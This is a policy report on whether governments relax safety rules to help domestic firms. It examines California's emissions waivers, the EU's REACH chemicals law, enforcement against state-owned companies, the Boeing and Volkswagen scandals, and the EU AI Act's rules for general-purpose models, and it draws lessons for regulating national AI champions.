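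The second Trump administration chose a method that a later president can't easily reverse. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a federal agency's new rules by a simple majority in the Senate, where most laws need 60 of 100 votes. The agency then can't issue substantially the same rule again unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The EPA had always said that its waivers weren't rules, but in February 2025 it relabelled three of them as rules and sent them to Congress. One let California end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and the others covered electric lorries and lorry exhaust.

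Congress cancelled the waivers even though its own audit office and the Senate's adviser on procedure had both concluded that the act didn't apply. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States*. In July 2026 an appeals court was still deciding who could take part in the suit, and it ruled that three trade groups representing carmakers or car dealers had a right to join, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

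In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including one from 2009, and in July it sent two more. California sued over the June referrals. On 2 September Judge Howell ordered the agency to undo them while the case continues, and wrote that the agency had invited the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink". If the administration had succeeded, California would have been barred indefinitely from regulating exhaust, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*.

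The Senate had expected to vote on some of the waivers in September but didn't, and officials say it has in effect run out of time. On 4 November the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, and several colleagues asked an appeals court to overturn Howell's order, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*. Unless the states win their suit, California has lost the three waivers that Congress cancelled in 2025. For now it keeps the four that Howell's order protects.

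This is a clear loosening of safety rules, but it doesn't look like a race to the bottom. The administration said it wanted to end what it called the electric vehicle mandate and give buyers more choice, and it didn't point to a rival country that had relaxed its limits. Industry pressure is a better explanation. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief before the 2025 vote, and the oil industry has opposed California's waivers for years. Carmakers had accepted strict limits in 2019, after spending the money to meet them, but some fought the much costlier requirement to stop selling petrol cars.

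California's position was fragile because the federal government could take away its power to set rules. A sovereign country whose strict AI rules spread abroad doesn't have that weakness, although a stronger trading partner can still press it to relax them.

### Were the costs too small to matter?

Vogel argues that written rules have not been competed downwards because, outside a handful of industries, meeting them has cost too little to force rich countries to choose between clean air and competitive companies. Voters in those countries want environmental protection, so governments provide it. Konisky agrees that controlling pollution usually costs companies little compared with their other expenses.

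The exceptions matter because a race can occur in a single industry if its costs are high. A study by Greenstone, cited by Holzinger and Sommerer, covered the first 15 years after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act. It found that counties that failed the federal air standards lost jobs, investment and output in their most polluting industries, compared with counties that met them. Xing and Kolstad found that lax rules abroad attracted American investment in heavily polluting industries but made no significant difference in cleaner ones. Surface mining may be another exception, since coal from one state competes with similar coal from the next, which would help explain why the lopsided pattern keeps appearing there.

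Officials can't easily tell a real threat to leave from a bluff. In a 2009 letter in the records of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, two oil industry groups warned that a waiver for California would bring "extraordinary" compliance costs and drive factories overseas. Konisky takes up Harrison's argument that a government's response to such warnings should depend on whether the company could really move, how much the economy would lose, and how many voters would object to weaker rules. A national AI champion that has promised to stay, as Cohere has, would find it hard to move, but the economy would lose a lot if it did, because it may be the only developer of its kind in the country.

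The cash costs of most AI safety rules are small compared with what developers spend. Brookings repeated an estimate that the EU's AI Act costs each company about €400,000. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, 7,500 times that amount. Testing a frontier model thoroughly costs more than €400,000, but probably a small fraction of the cost of training it. Vogel's explanation should therefore hold for AI too, at least for rules that require tests, documents and incident reports.

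It works less well for rules that delay a release. A power station that opens a month late still sells electricity for decades, but a new model may lead the market for less than a year. Suppose a model earns 100 a month for ten months, until a rival releases a better one. Tests that cost 10 take 1 per cent of its revenue, while a month's wait for approval takes 10 per cent, because the rival's release date doesn't move. A rule that forbids a valuable capability could cost even more, since the developer loses the customers who want that capability for as long as its rivals offer it.

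A champion that sells mainly to its own government, which wants a domestic supplier, loses few customers by releasing a model a month late, while a frontier developer selling to businesses around the world could lose many. A government could also shorten the delay by hiring enough examiners to test a model while its developer is still finishing it.

Much of the loss disappears if the rival has to wait as well. Both models then come out a month later, and each still has its ten months. A delay that looks ruinous to a government acting alone may do its developer very little harm under a common rule. European companies and ministers wanted common limits on pollution for the same reason.

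## How did Europe's strict chemical rules spread?

Vermont could copy California's car limits at little economic cost because it had no car industry to protect. Europe's chemicals law is harder to explain, since the governments that adopted it had a large chemical industry to protect. In 2003 the industry provided 1.2 million jobs and a trade surplus of more than €60 billion. It was among the three leading industries in 11 of the EU's 15 member countries, as the enterprise commissioner, Erkki Liikanen, told reporters in the European Commission's *Commission's proposal on Chemicals* (2003). The law, known as REACH, was weaker than its first draft, but governments in Asia still used it as a model for their own laws.

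### Who has to find the danger

Before REACH, EU law required companies to test any substance launched after 1981 once sales reached 10 kilograms a year, but not the 100,106 substances already on the market, which made up more than 99 per cent of the volume sold. Officials picked about 140 of these older substances for a full risk assessment and finished only a few. They could demand more tests only after showing that a substance might pose a serious risk, which the Commission admitted was almost impossible without test results. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2003)644-1* (2003) gives the Commission's reasons for changing the law.

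American officials had the same problem under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The law failed to regulate chemicals already on sale and made it very hard for the EPA to act, according to *Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment*. In the best-known example, a federal court in 1991 struck down most of the agency's ban on asbestos, which causes cancer, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome rule.

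REACH, the EU's chemicals law, requires companies to identify the dangers of their chemicals. To sell a substance in the EU, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of it a year must gather data on its properties and register it with the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki. Above 10 tonnes a year, the company must also submit a report assessing the substance's safety. Up to about 1,500 of the most dangerous substances, such as those that cause cancer, may need official permission for each use. The law took effect in June 2007 and phased in registration until 2018, according to the European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH); European Chemicals Agency*. Because registration is a condition of sale, it applies to a factory in Texas that exports to Europe as much as to one in Germany.

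Congress reformed the American law in 2016. The EPA must now evaluate chemicals already on sale and no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. But the agency still does the assessments that REACH assigns to companies. "Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment" puts the backlog at more than 80,000 substances, far more than the agency can assess by traditional methods.

### What the industry's home governments removed

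The Commission outlined the new system in February 2001, and the member governments' environment ministers and the European Parliament asked for something stronger. Industry then campaigned against it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bulldozing REACH* (2005) reports that German companies portrayed the plan as a Swedish initiative, from a country with little chemical production to lose. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its judgements need some caution, but it quotes many of the lobbyists directly. It also cites a study for Germany's industry federation that put the worst case at 2.35 million lost German jobs. That is almost twice the number of jobs Liikanen counted in the whole EU chemical industry, so most of the predicted losses must have been in industries that buy chemicals.

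The Commission published a draft of the rules in May 2003 and took comments until 10 July. In August, Germany's environment and economy ministers, its chemical companies and the chemical workers' union jointly asked for changes, according to Agence Europe's *German government, chemical industry and trade unions* (2003). On 20 September, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder met in Berlin and wrote to the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, about their concerns. Minder and Parker (2003) reported the letter on the front page of the Financial Times.

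The Danish prime minister confirmed one of the leaders' requests in a reply to his parliament, eu.dk's *Spm. nr. S 836* (2003, in Danish). He said his government had received a copy of the letter, in which the three leaders urged the Commission to let the competitiveness ministers "play an effective role" in handling the law. This would give more influence to ministers responsible for industry, at the expense of the environment ministers who had wanted a stronger law. Two days after the letter, on Germany's initiative, most of the competitiveness ministers asked the Commission for less red tape, according to Agence Europe's *Most industry ministers confirm hostility to draft legislation on chemical products* (2003).

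The Commission's formal proposal of 29 October 2003 dropped or softened several duties, and most of those changes survived into the final law.

| Duty in the May 2003 draft | What the final law requires |
|---|---|
| Register polymers, the large molecules that make up plastics | No registration, though the Commission may propose it later |
| Assess the safety of substances sold in amounts of 1 to 10 tonnes a year | No safety report, and fewer tests |
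| Assess the safety of chemicals that a company buys and uses | An assessment only in limited cases |
| Take general care to avoid harm, as a legal duty | No separate duty, though the law names this as a principle it is based on |

The Commission's estimate of direct costs over 11 years fell from €12.6 billion to €2.3 billion. Liikanen attributed the fall to the public consultation, in which industry had sent 42 per cent of more than 6,000 responses. Leblond (2003), in *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation*, attributed it to industry lobbying and the three leaders' intervention. The consultation had closed ten weeks before the leaders wrote, so their letter probably reinforced cuts that officials were already considering. Either way, the home governments of large chemical companies got a lighter law after openly asking for one on grounds of competitiveness.

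The United States also tried to weaken REACH. According to the Observatory, Secretary of State Colin Powell sent cables telling American diplomats to lobby national governments, which he thought would care more than the Commission about jobs and competitiveness. Greg Lebedev, who headed the American chemical industry's trade association, warned his members that the Europeans meant to export their system to the United States. A government with lax rules can therefore lobby against a strict foreign rule before it passes, and it can recruit the strict country's own industry to help.

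In November 2005 the European Parliament approved a compromise on registration, described as "diluted" in its own summary, but it also voted, by 324 to 263, to make companies replace the most dangerous substances as soon as safer ones became available. The final deal of December 2006 kept much of the registration compromise but softened the replacement requirement, so a company can keep using some of these substances if it shows that it adequately controls the risk.

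After the vote, *European Parliament adopts REACH* (2006), a statement by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), complained that safety reports would cover only a third of the chemicals originally planned. The Commission's figures are consistent with this. Of about 30,000 substances that companies would have to register, some 20,000 were sold in amounts of 1 to 10 tonnes, too little to require a safety report.

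The cuts left workers and consumers less protected than the draft would have. They are still better protected than under the old law, except from some new substances. Companies can now sell up to a tonne of a new chemical without registering it, up from 10 kilograms under the old law. Favouritism towards an industry explains these cuts well, but a race to the bottom doesn't, because no foreign government loosened its own chemical rules in reply.

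### Governments that followed

METI's *Amendment of the Chemical Substances Control Law* (2009) lists REACH among the developments behind that year's change to Japan's chemicals law. Since April 2011, companies have had to report each year how much they make or import of any chemical above a set amount, including old ones. Officials choose which chemicals to examine and can then demand data on their hazards. Japan adopted REACH's coverage of old chemicals but left most of the assessment with the government. Another motive for the change was an agreement between countries at a 2002 summit to minimise the harm from chemicals by 2020. The amendment also relaxed one rule, to allow exceptional uses of treaty-controlled chemicals in products such as semiconductors.

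South Korea came closer to the EU's rules. Its law, widely known as K-REACH, has been in force since 2015, and *Predicting PBT and CMR properties of substances of very high concern (SVHCs)* describes it as inspired by the EU's. The government also had domestic reasons for the law, including chemical accidents and worries about Korean companies' competitiveness, and it weakened some parts of the European model to suit local conditions.

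Turkey's version, KKDIK, dates from 2017 and is very similar to REACH, according to *Internationalization of Read-Across as a Validated New Approach Method (NAM)*. But Turkey is a candidate for EU membership and must align its laws with the EU's, so KKDIK is weak evidence of what trade alone can do. Countries that aren't trying to join the EU wouldn't have this reason to copy its AI rules.

The United States is the most doubtful case of European influence. *Chemicals Policy Gap* (Brown, 2009) summarises a 2009 review by Wilson and Schwarzman that called for urgent reform because Europe had moved ahead. Congress acted seven years later, but in the meantime states had been writing their own chemical rules, and companies wanted a single federal law. Congress partly met this demand by limiting what states can do about chemicals that the EPA has dealt with. California's Safer Consumer Products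 rules, in force since 2013, do borrow directly from Europe, taking some of their chemicals of concern from EU lists.

"Computational Approaches to Chemical Hazard Assessment" also credits REACH with prompting similar efforts in China, Taiwan, Malaysia and India. Similar rules alone don't show whether a country followed Europe or was tightening its rules anyway. In *Who Embraces Technical Barriers to Trade?*, Cha and Koo (2020) ranked countries by how closely they had aligned their rules with REACH, then tested statistically what explained the differences. Countries with closer ties to others through international communication had aligned more, as had those under more pressure to compete for export markets. Links through intergovernmental institutions made no significant difference. The result supports the California effect, because competition for exports appears to have made rules stricter,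 although a correlation across countries can't rule out every other explanation.

Government copying of Europe's rules is well documented, at least in East Asia. Those governments copied selectively, and the evidence about their motives is only moderately strong.

### What companies did outside Europe

The de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies voluntarily apply European standards to products they sell outside Europe. A Korean manufacturer that registers a solvent in Helsinki to sell it in Europe is only obeying European law.

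Once a company has paid for a toxicity test, it can reuse the result at almost no cost, and South Korea's K-REACH encourages companies to use existing data. Suppose that testing a substance costs 100 and the paperwork for each country costs 20. An exporter already registered in Europe then pays 20 to register in South Korea, while a local rival with no European business pays 120. The exporter has little reason to fight a Korean law modelled on REACH and may even gain from one. The saving shrinks if several companies paid for the test together, because the exporter may need the others' permission to reuse it.

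Foreign regulators can benefit even if companies do nothing abroad, because the European agency publishes much of the safety information online. If a German company's dossier shows that a chemical is hazardous, that finding also applies in Ohio.

Bans spread less easily, because a paint maker can leave a restricted solvent out of the tins it sells in France and keep it in those it sells in Brazil. Wilson and Schwarzman warned that the United States would become a market for hazardous chemicals that Europe had banned, the opposite of the Brussels effect, but they did not measure whether this happened. There is much less evidence on voluntary compliance by companies than on copying by governments, and none of it is as direct as Frankenreiter's count of privacy policies. The economics suggest that REACH spread knowledge about chemicals more than it changed which chemicals companies sold.

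### Brussels stops tightening

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in its 2020 chemicals strategy, and campaigners hoped it would make the law stricter. After several delays, officials produced a version in September 2025, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality reviewer, rejected it on 26 September. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

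Roswall gave competitiveness as a reason for dropping the revision. She said the industry needed certainty and was suffering from high energy costs and Asian competition, according to *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*, an AFP report in The Daily Tribune. A month earlier, *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules* (Weizman, 2026) reported that the chemicals lobby had been pressing the Commission to drop the review. The Commission can still make minor changes through a procedure that bypasses Parliament.

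The Commission has also proposed simplifying related laws on hazard labels, cosmetics and fertiliser registration, again citing competitiveness as its aim. It estimates that industry would save at least €363 million a year, according to Europalov. The European Parliament and member governments reached a provisional deal in June 2026, which Parliament presented in *Chemicals* (2026) as adding flexibility while keeping protection high. That may be true of some parts, such as the fertiliser change, which replaces special data requirements with the standard REACH ones.

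Sponsorship of the chemical industry has grown at the same time. In July 2026, environmental groups accused an EU-backed chemical alliance of putting polluters first (Euronews, *Green groups say EU-backed chemical alliance puts polluters first*, 2026).

The Commission's *A European Chemicals Industry Action Plan* reports that the European industry's share of the world market has more than halved since 2003. The decline began before REACH took effect, and Europe's share can fall simply because China's industry grows faster. Roswall blamed energy prices and foreign competition, not lax rules abroad. China, the main rival, has been tightening its own chemical rules.

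Officials still use the existing law to restrict individual substances. They adopted 11 restrictions between 2022 and July 2026 and had six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026). But the Commission has given up on tightening the law more broadly, to spare an industry it wants to help.

### Why a weakened law still became a model

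Foreign governments compared REACH with their own laws, not with its stricter first draft. Most of those laws required little or no data on chemicals already on sale. Even after the cuts, REACH required companies to register about 30,000 substances, which was enough to make Europe the model to copy. The cuts may even have helped REACH spread, since a cheaper law is easier for a government with its own chemical industry to adopt, though nobody can test this.

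Germany, France and Britain, which backed Europe's chemical industry, also had less power over the law than a government backing its only AI developer would have. They had to agree it with countries that had few chemical companies and with a European Parliament that wanted stricter rules on the most dangerous substances. They were protecting a whole industry, although executives of one company, Germany's BASF, led both of the main European business lobbies against REACH in 2003. The three governments could delete duties from the draft but could not stop the law, whereas a national government that controls its own parliament and has one champion to protect could do both.

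## Do governments go easier on firms they own or promote?

When Germany, France and Britain weakened REACH, every chemical company in the market got the lighter rules. Weak enforcement, however, can favour a single company. Researchers can detect this favouritism by comparing companies within one country, but not by comparing countries. For example, a city-owned power station and a privately owned one face the same pollution law, inspectors and foreign competition. If the inspectors are more lenient with one of them, rivalry between governments can't explain the difference, so ownership is the likelier reason.

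Ownership is the only form of government sponsorship that researchers have measured. For private companies that a government promotes, the best evidence comes from official inquiries into accidents and scandals.

### American power plants, hospitals and water utilities

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro expected public facilities to break more rules than private ones. A private power company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers. A city that owns a power plant has to find the money through politics, and voters dislike higher bills. The city also loses less by breaking the rules, because it has few competitors and can ask friendly politicians for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of legal fights over a dam and then got an exemption from Congress.

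Regulators have their own reasons to go easy on public bodies. Fining a public hospital takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and a regulator can't realistically threaten to close a city's only water supplier. Officials may also sympathise with fellow public servants.

Konisky and Teodoro tested whether governments go easier on facilities they own, using data on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the utilities. The comparison of public and private facilities controls for size, state, year, local income and other factors.

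| Outcome | Government-owned compared with private | Size of the gap | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals out of compliance during a year | 9% more often | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% more often | About 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Plants and hospitals fined after a violation | 20% less often | About 5 percentage points | Yes |
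| Plants and hospitals punished in any way after a violation | 1% less often | Close to zero | No |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | 0.02 a year for each utility | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | 0.18 a year for each utility | Yes |
| Water utilities facing formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less often | About 3 percentage points | No |

The compliance gap is real but small. In a typical year about 11 in every 100 plants and hospitals were out of compliance, and government ownership added roughly one more. The gap was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility, although that meant comparing city incinerators with private aluminium smelters. The evidence that governments are lenient toward facilities they own comes mainly from fines.

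These figures may understate how lenient a national government would be with its own champion. Local governments owned 87 per cent of the public power plants, while state agencies did much of the enforcing, so the regulator usually had no financial stake in the plant. In Indiana University's announcement, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can bring its own problems, such as less accountability.

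A much larger study, *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (2020), covers 317,587 American water systems since 1988. Public systems exceeded contaminant limits and broke water treatment rules more often than private ones. But private systems more often failed to test their water or report the results, the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found. System size may explain the disagreement, because Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people.

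Skipping tests can make a private water system look cleaner than it is. Suppose two systems each have unsafe water on 10 days out of 100. The public one tests every day and records 10 contamination violations. The private one skips 20 days, including 6 of the unsafe ones, so it records only 4. A missed test also usually brings a lighter penalty than a failed one. AI developers run many of their own safety tests too, so a developer that tests less thoroughly may end up with a better record.

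### China's centrally owned companies

China's government openly set out to turn its largest state firms into global competitors, so they resemble national AI champions more closely than an American water utility does. *Central Protectionism in China* (Eaton and Kostka, 2017) covers 2,370 reported environmental violations between 2004 and 2016 by companies owned by the central government. Six companies accounted for 62 per cent of them: the electricity generators Guodian, Huadian, Huaneng and Datang, and the oil companies Sinopec and CNPC.

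That share is weak evidence of how state ownership affects compliance. Eaton and Kostka didn't adjust it for company size, and a company with hundreds of coal-fired power stations will probably break more rules than an equally careful one with two. They also had no private companies for comparison, and they note that earlier research mostly blamed small private polluters. But the state-owned companies' political influence probably kept some of their violations out of the records.

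Their explanation of how the companies escape punishment is more useful. It draws on more than 190 interviews with officials, managers and others between 2010 and 2012. Regulators often had to discipline someone at least as senior as themselves, which Wang Junhao, a Chinese scholar of regulation, compared to a cat trying to catch a mouse when "the mouse is bigger than the cat". In 2010 the heads of 54 of the roughly 120 centrally owned companies held the rank of minister.

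The companies' managers also had little to gain from obeying. The state body that holds the government's shares judged them mainly on profit and return on equity, and the environment ministry had no part in those evaluations. In Shanxi province, district officials asked two state-owned power companies to save energy. When the companies refused, the officials appealed to the city, the province and finally the parent company in Beijing, without success. The officials also worried that pushing harder would make the companies cut off the district's electricity.

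Some officials did act. In 2013 the environment ministry announced that it would stop approving new projects by Sinopec and PetroChina, CNPC's main subsidiary, because they had missed pollution targets. That year the city of Anqing fined Sinopec 90,000 yuan after an accident, a trivial sum for one of the world's largest companies. Even that fine depended on unusual circumstances, according to Eaton and Kostka. A former vice-mayor had just taken over the city's environment bureau and had the ministry's support. Since 2015 the law has allowed much larger fines, including daily penalties for companies that keep breaking the rules.

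*New evidence on the soft budget constraint* (Maurel and Pernet, 2020) offers a better test of whether state firms respond to rules. In 2006 China's five-year plan set targets for cutting sulphur dioxide, which comes largely from burning coal, with stricter targets for some provinces than others. Cities with little state-owned industry cut their emissions by about 5 per cent in response, while cities dominated by state firms showed no clear reduction. The two groups had almost the same average income per person, so wealth is unlikely to explain the difference. In an earlier version, Maurel and Pernet attributed the fall to the private sector.

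The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for companies that expect the state to cover their losses. Such a company has little reason to fear a fine, because a subsidy or a cheap loan can replace the money. Maurel and Pernet think this is why the targets failed in cities dominated by state firms. They also point to large companies' bargaining power over local officials, which a large private employer might have too. A champion that depends on repeated public funding could also come to see little reason to fear fines.

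### Evidence that state ownership improves behaviour

*Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about state-owned companies, using data on 3,902 listed companies in 44 countries between 2004 and 2017. It counted a company as state-owned if governments held at least a quarter of the votes or of the freely traded shares. On a commercial rating of environmental efforts from 0 to 100, state-owned companies averaged 59.3 and the others 53.0. The gap was about 3.3 points after adjusting for size, profitability, industry, country and other differences. State-owned companies also emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets.

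Some evidence suggests that governments used their shares to improve companies' behaviour. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, state-owned companies' ratings rose about 3 points more than other companies'. State-owned companies' ratings also rose when a country's government moved to the left. Their advantage was largest in countries with weak environmental rules, which fits the idea that governments sometimes direct the companies they own instead of regulating all companies.

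The ratings measure effort and reputation more than compliance with the law. Analysts compile them from sources such as company reports, company websites and the news media. Eaton and Kostka describe how Sinopec received a Chinese award for social responsibility in 2013, ten days after one of its pipelines leaked and caught fire, killing 62 people. The carbon figures are harder to embellish, but they cover fewer than half of the observations.

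Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied compliance at 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities that discharged waste water in six American states from 1997 to 2016. The University of Kansas summarises their results in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*. Enforcement action against a government-owned facility reduced its later violations, but action against private facilities had no significant effect. City sewage plants broke pollution limits more often than private facilities, and regulators took action against them more often. Other government-owned facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones and received less attention from regulators.

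Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that public managers may respond to fines for reasons other than money. A modest fine hardly affects a large company's profits, but it can embarrass a city official who has to explain it to the mayor.

### Why the studies disagree

A regulator can be more lenient with public facilities even if they respond more strongly to enforcement. Suppose it fines 25 of every 100 private violators but only 20 of every 100 public ones, and each fine prevents one later violation at a public facility and none at a private one. The public facilities then improve more, but the leniency is still a mistake, because five more fines would have prevented five more violations. If state-owned companies do respond better, enforcement against them is especially worthwhile.

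A lack of money explains some of the violations by public utilities. A city sewage plant has to treat whatever arrives, and its managers may lack the budget to replace old equipment. Earnhart and Jacobson's results suggest that forces beyond the managers' control cause some of these plants' violations. A lack of money is a poor explanation for violations by a well-funded AI developer, since its sponsor usually offers more money than the developer could otherwise raise.

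Ownership gives a government more influence over a company, but what the government wants probably matters more for safety. China's state shareholder rewarded growth and profit, and its companies put pollution rules second. Where governments wanted cleaner industry, as after Fukushima, the companies they owned moved further in that direction than others did. Canada's conditions for investing in Cohere set targets for jobs and computing infrastructure but none for safety. If Canadian officials monitor the jobs closely and the safety work loosely, Cohere's managers will have much the same incentives as Sinopec's.

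The favourable results may not apply to many AI champions. Hsu and colleagues found no benefit when the shareholder was a foreign government or a sovereign wealth fund, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. Canada's planned stake in Cohere, about 4 per cent, is far below the study's threshold for state ownership.

### Regulators that also promoted an industry

Governments can protect companies they don't own. In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1972 the commission opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor's core from melting after a pipe breaks. Some of its own experts testified that they doubted its safety criteria. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, finding that the public interest required separate bodies for regulation and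 development. By then, supporters of nuclear power also wanted the split, because distrust of the regulator was bad for the industry.

Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's independent commission reported in 2012 that the agency and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could do this. The agency also knew that the company had not prepared for one, but gave no specific order to do so. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. In one of its examples, a separate safety body told power companies they needn't plan for a long power outage, then asked them to write the justification.

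Tokyo Electric was a private company at the time, so a financial stake can't explain the leniency. The ministry's commitment to nuclear power and the regulators' dependence on the industry for expertise are better explanations.

Removing a regulator's legal duty to promote an industry may not stop it from favouring a firm in that industry. In 1996 Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) duty to promote aviation. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. The final report of the House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, criticised a system in which the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification. Some of those employees knew of problems and didn't tell the FAA. The committee also found that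 FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, which added to the pressure. But the committee blamed Boeing's concealment and the regulator's weak oversight, and did not say American officials were matching looser European rules. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft first, and Europe followed. The American regulator waited until 13 March 2019, two days after China.

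Volkswagen's diesel cheating is a clear case of foreign officials catching what the home government missed. The company programmed its cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. American researchers noticed that the cars polluted far more on the road, and the EPA and California's regulator pressed the company until it admitted the cheating in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20 per cent of Volkswagen's votes, enough to block major decisions, and the federal motor authority that approved many of the cars is part of the transport ministry.

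The evidence that Germany's stake in Volkswagen explains its failure to catch the company's cheating on emissions tests is mixed. A European Parliament committee reported in 2017 that no EU country had searched cars for cheating software before the scandal, including countries with no carmaker to protect. Carmakers could also choose which country's authority approved a model, so an authority that checked too strictly risked losing business. American officials also had more experience, because the EPA had settled a similar case against makers of lorry engines in 1998. Those makers included the American companies Caterpillar and Cummins, so the EPA was not simply tougher on foreign firms.

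These four cases show ways a regulator with a dual mandate can fail, but not how often. All four are known because something went badly wrong, and nobody has counted the such regulators that did their job well. In each case, the weakness lasted for years before an accident, a scandal or a public hearing exposed it.

### How far an AI developer resembles these companies

A government may be unable to do without a national AI champion. If ministries build their services on the champion's models, a regulator that bans one of those models will disrupt the government's own work. A threat to close the company would be no more believable than a threat to shut off a city's water.

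In most other ways a water utility is a poor comparison. It has no rivals competing for its customers, so it gains little by cutting safety to move faster. The people who drink its water can vote against the officials who run it, whereas a leaked AI model could harm people in other countries, who have no such vote. Inspectors can also measure lead in water against a fixed limit, but many AI dangers have no agreed limit, which would make favouritism towards a champion harder to prove.

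Boeing is a closer match for AI champions. It has very few rivals, its government treats it as a strategic asset, and its engineers know far more about its products than officials do. If a government lacked qualified staff and let an AI developer certify its own models, it would repeat the arrangement that the House committee criticised. The similarity is greatest for American frontier developers. A smaller champion such as Cohere is less able to use its expertise to avoid scrutiny, and it may welcome an outside check that reassures foreign customers.

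Volkswagen's case suggests that a foreign regulator can partly make up for a lenient one at home. American officials could test the cars on the road without Germany's permission, and any government can similarly test an AI model that the public can use. But foreign regulators cannot inspect models used only in-house or the security of model weights, so for those risks other countries depend heavily on the developer's home government, which has the most reason to go easy on the company.

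## What has Europe done to its AI rules while building its own developers?

France owns part of Mistral, but only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models in the European Union's AI Act. A French regulator therefore can't overlook a failing at Mistral the way Germany's motor authority missed Volkswagen's cheating. A government that wants lighter rules for its developer has to persuade the Commission or get other member governments and the European Parliament to agree to change the law. France and Germany sought lighter rules before the Act was finished.

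### What the AI Act requires

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU, as the law firm Cooley explains. Its duties start in stages.

One group of duties covers high-risk uses. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI that keeps a regulated product safe, such as a medical device or a machine, can also count as high-risk. Suppliers must manage the risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties depend on what a system is for, so a simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable chatbot usually isn't.

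Another group of rules covers general-purpose AI models, whatever customers do with them. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities, must also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its dangers, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The legal text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the basic duties but none of the additional ones, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

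The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception (Taylor Wessing, a law firm, describes the procedure). If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, the roughly 1,000 chips that each South Korean team receives would reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Only a handful of models had passed it when the Act became law. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who drafted the Act's safety code said they had expected 5 to 15 companies to face the heavier duties, and warned that the threshold might soon stop identifying the right companies. A national champion could therefore pass the threshold while well behind the frontier.

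### The attempt to remove binding rules in 2023

By November 2023, the negotiators had agreed to regulate models in tiers, with stricter controls for the most powerful, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. France, Germany and Italy then opposed this approach. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had been lobbying against binding rules on models, and one of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

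In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy asked for rules under which "European players can emerge" in the global AI race. The Decoder reported that Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said a place in the world's "top AI league" depended on regulating what people use AI for. The lobbying, the timing and the request all suggest that the three governments wanted to help European developers compete.

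| Subject | What the three governments wanted | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the rules | The uses of AI, not the technology | Both, with a separate chapter on general-purpose models |
| Legal force | "Mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to show compliance |
| Tiers | None | Two, with heavier duties for models with systemic risk |
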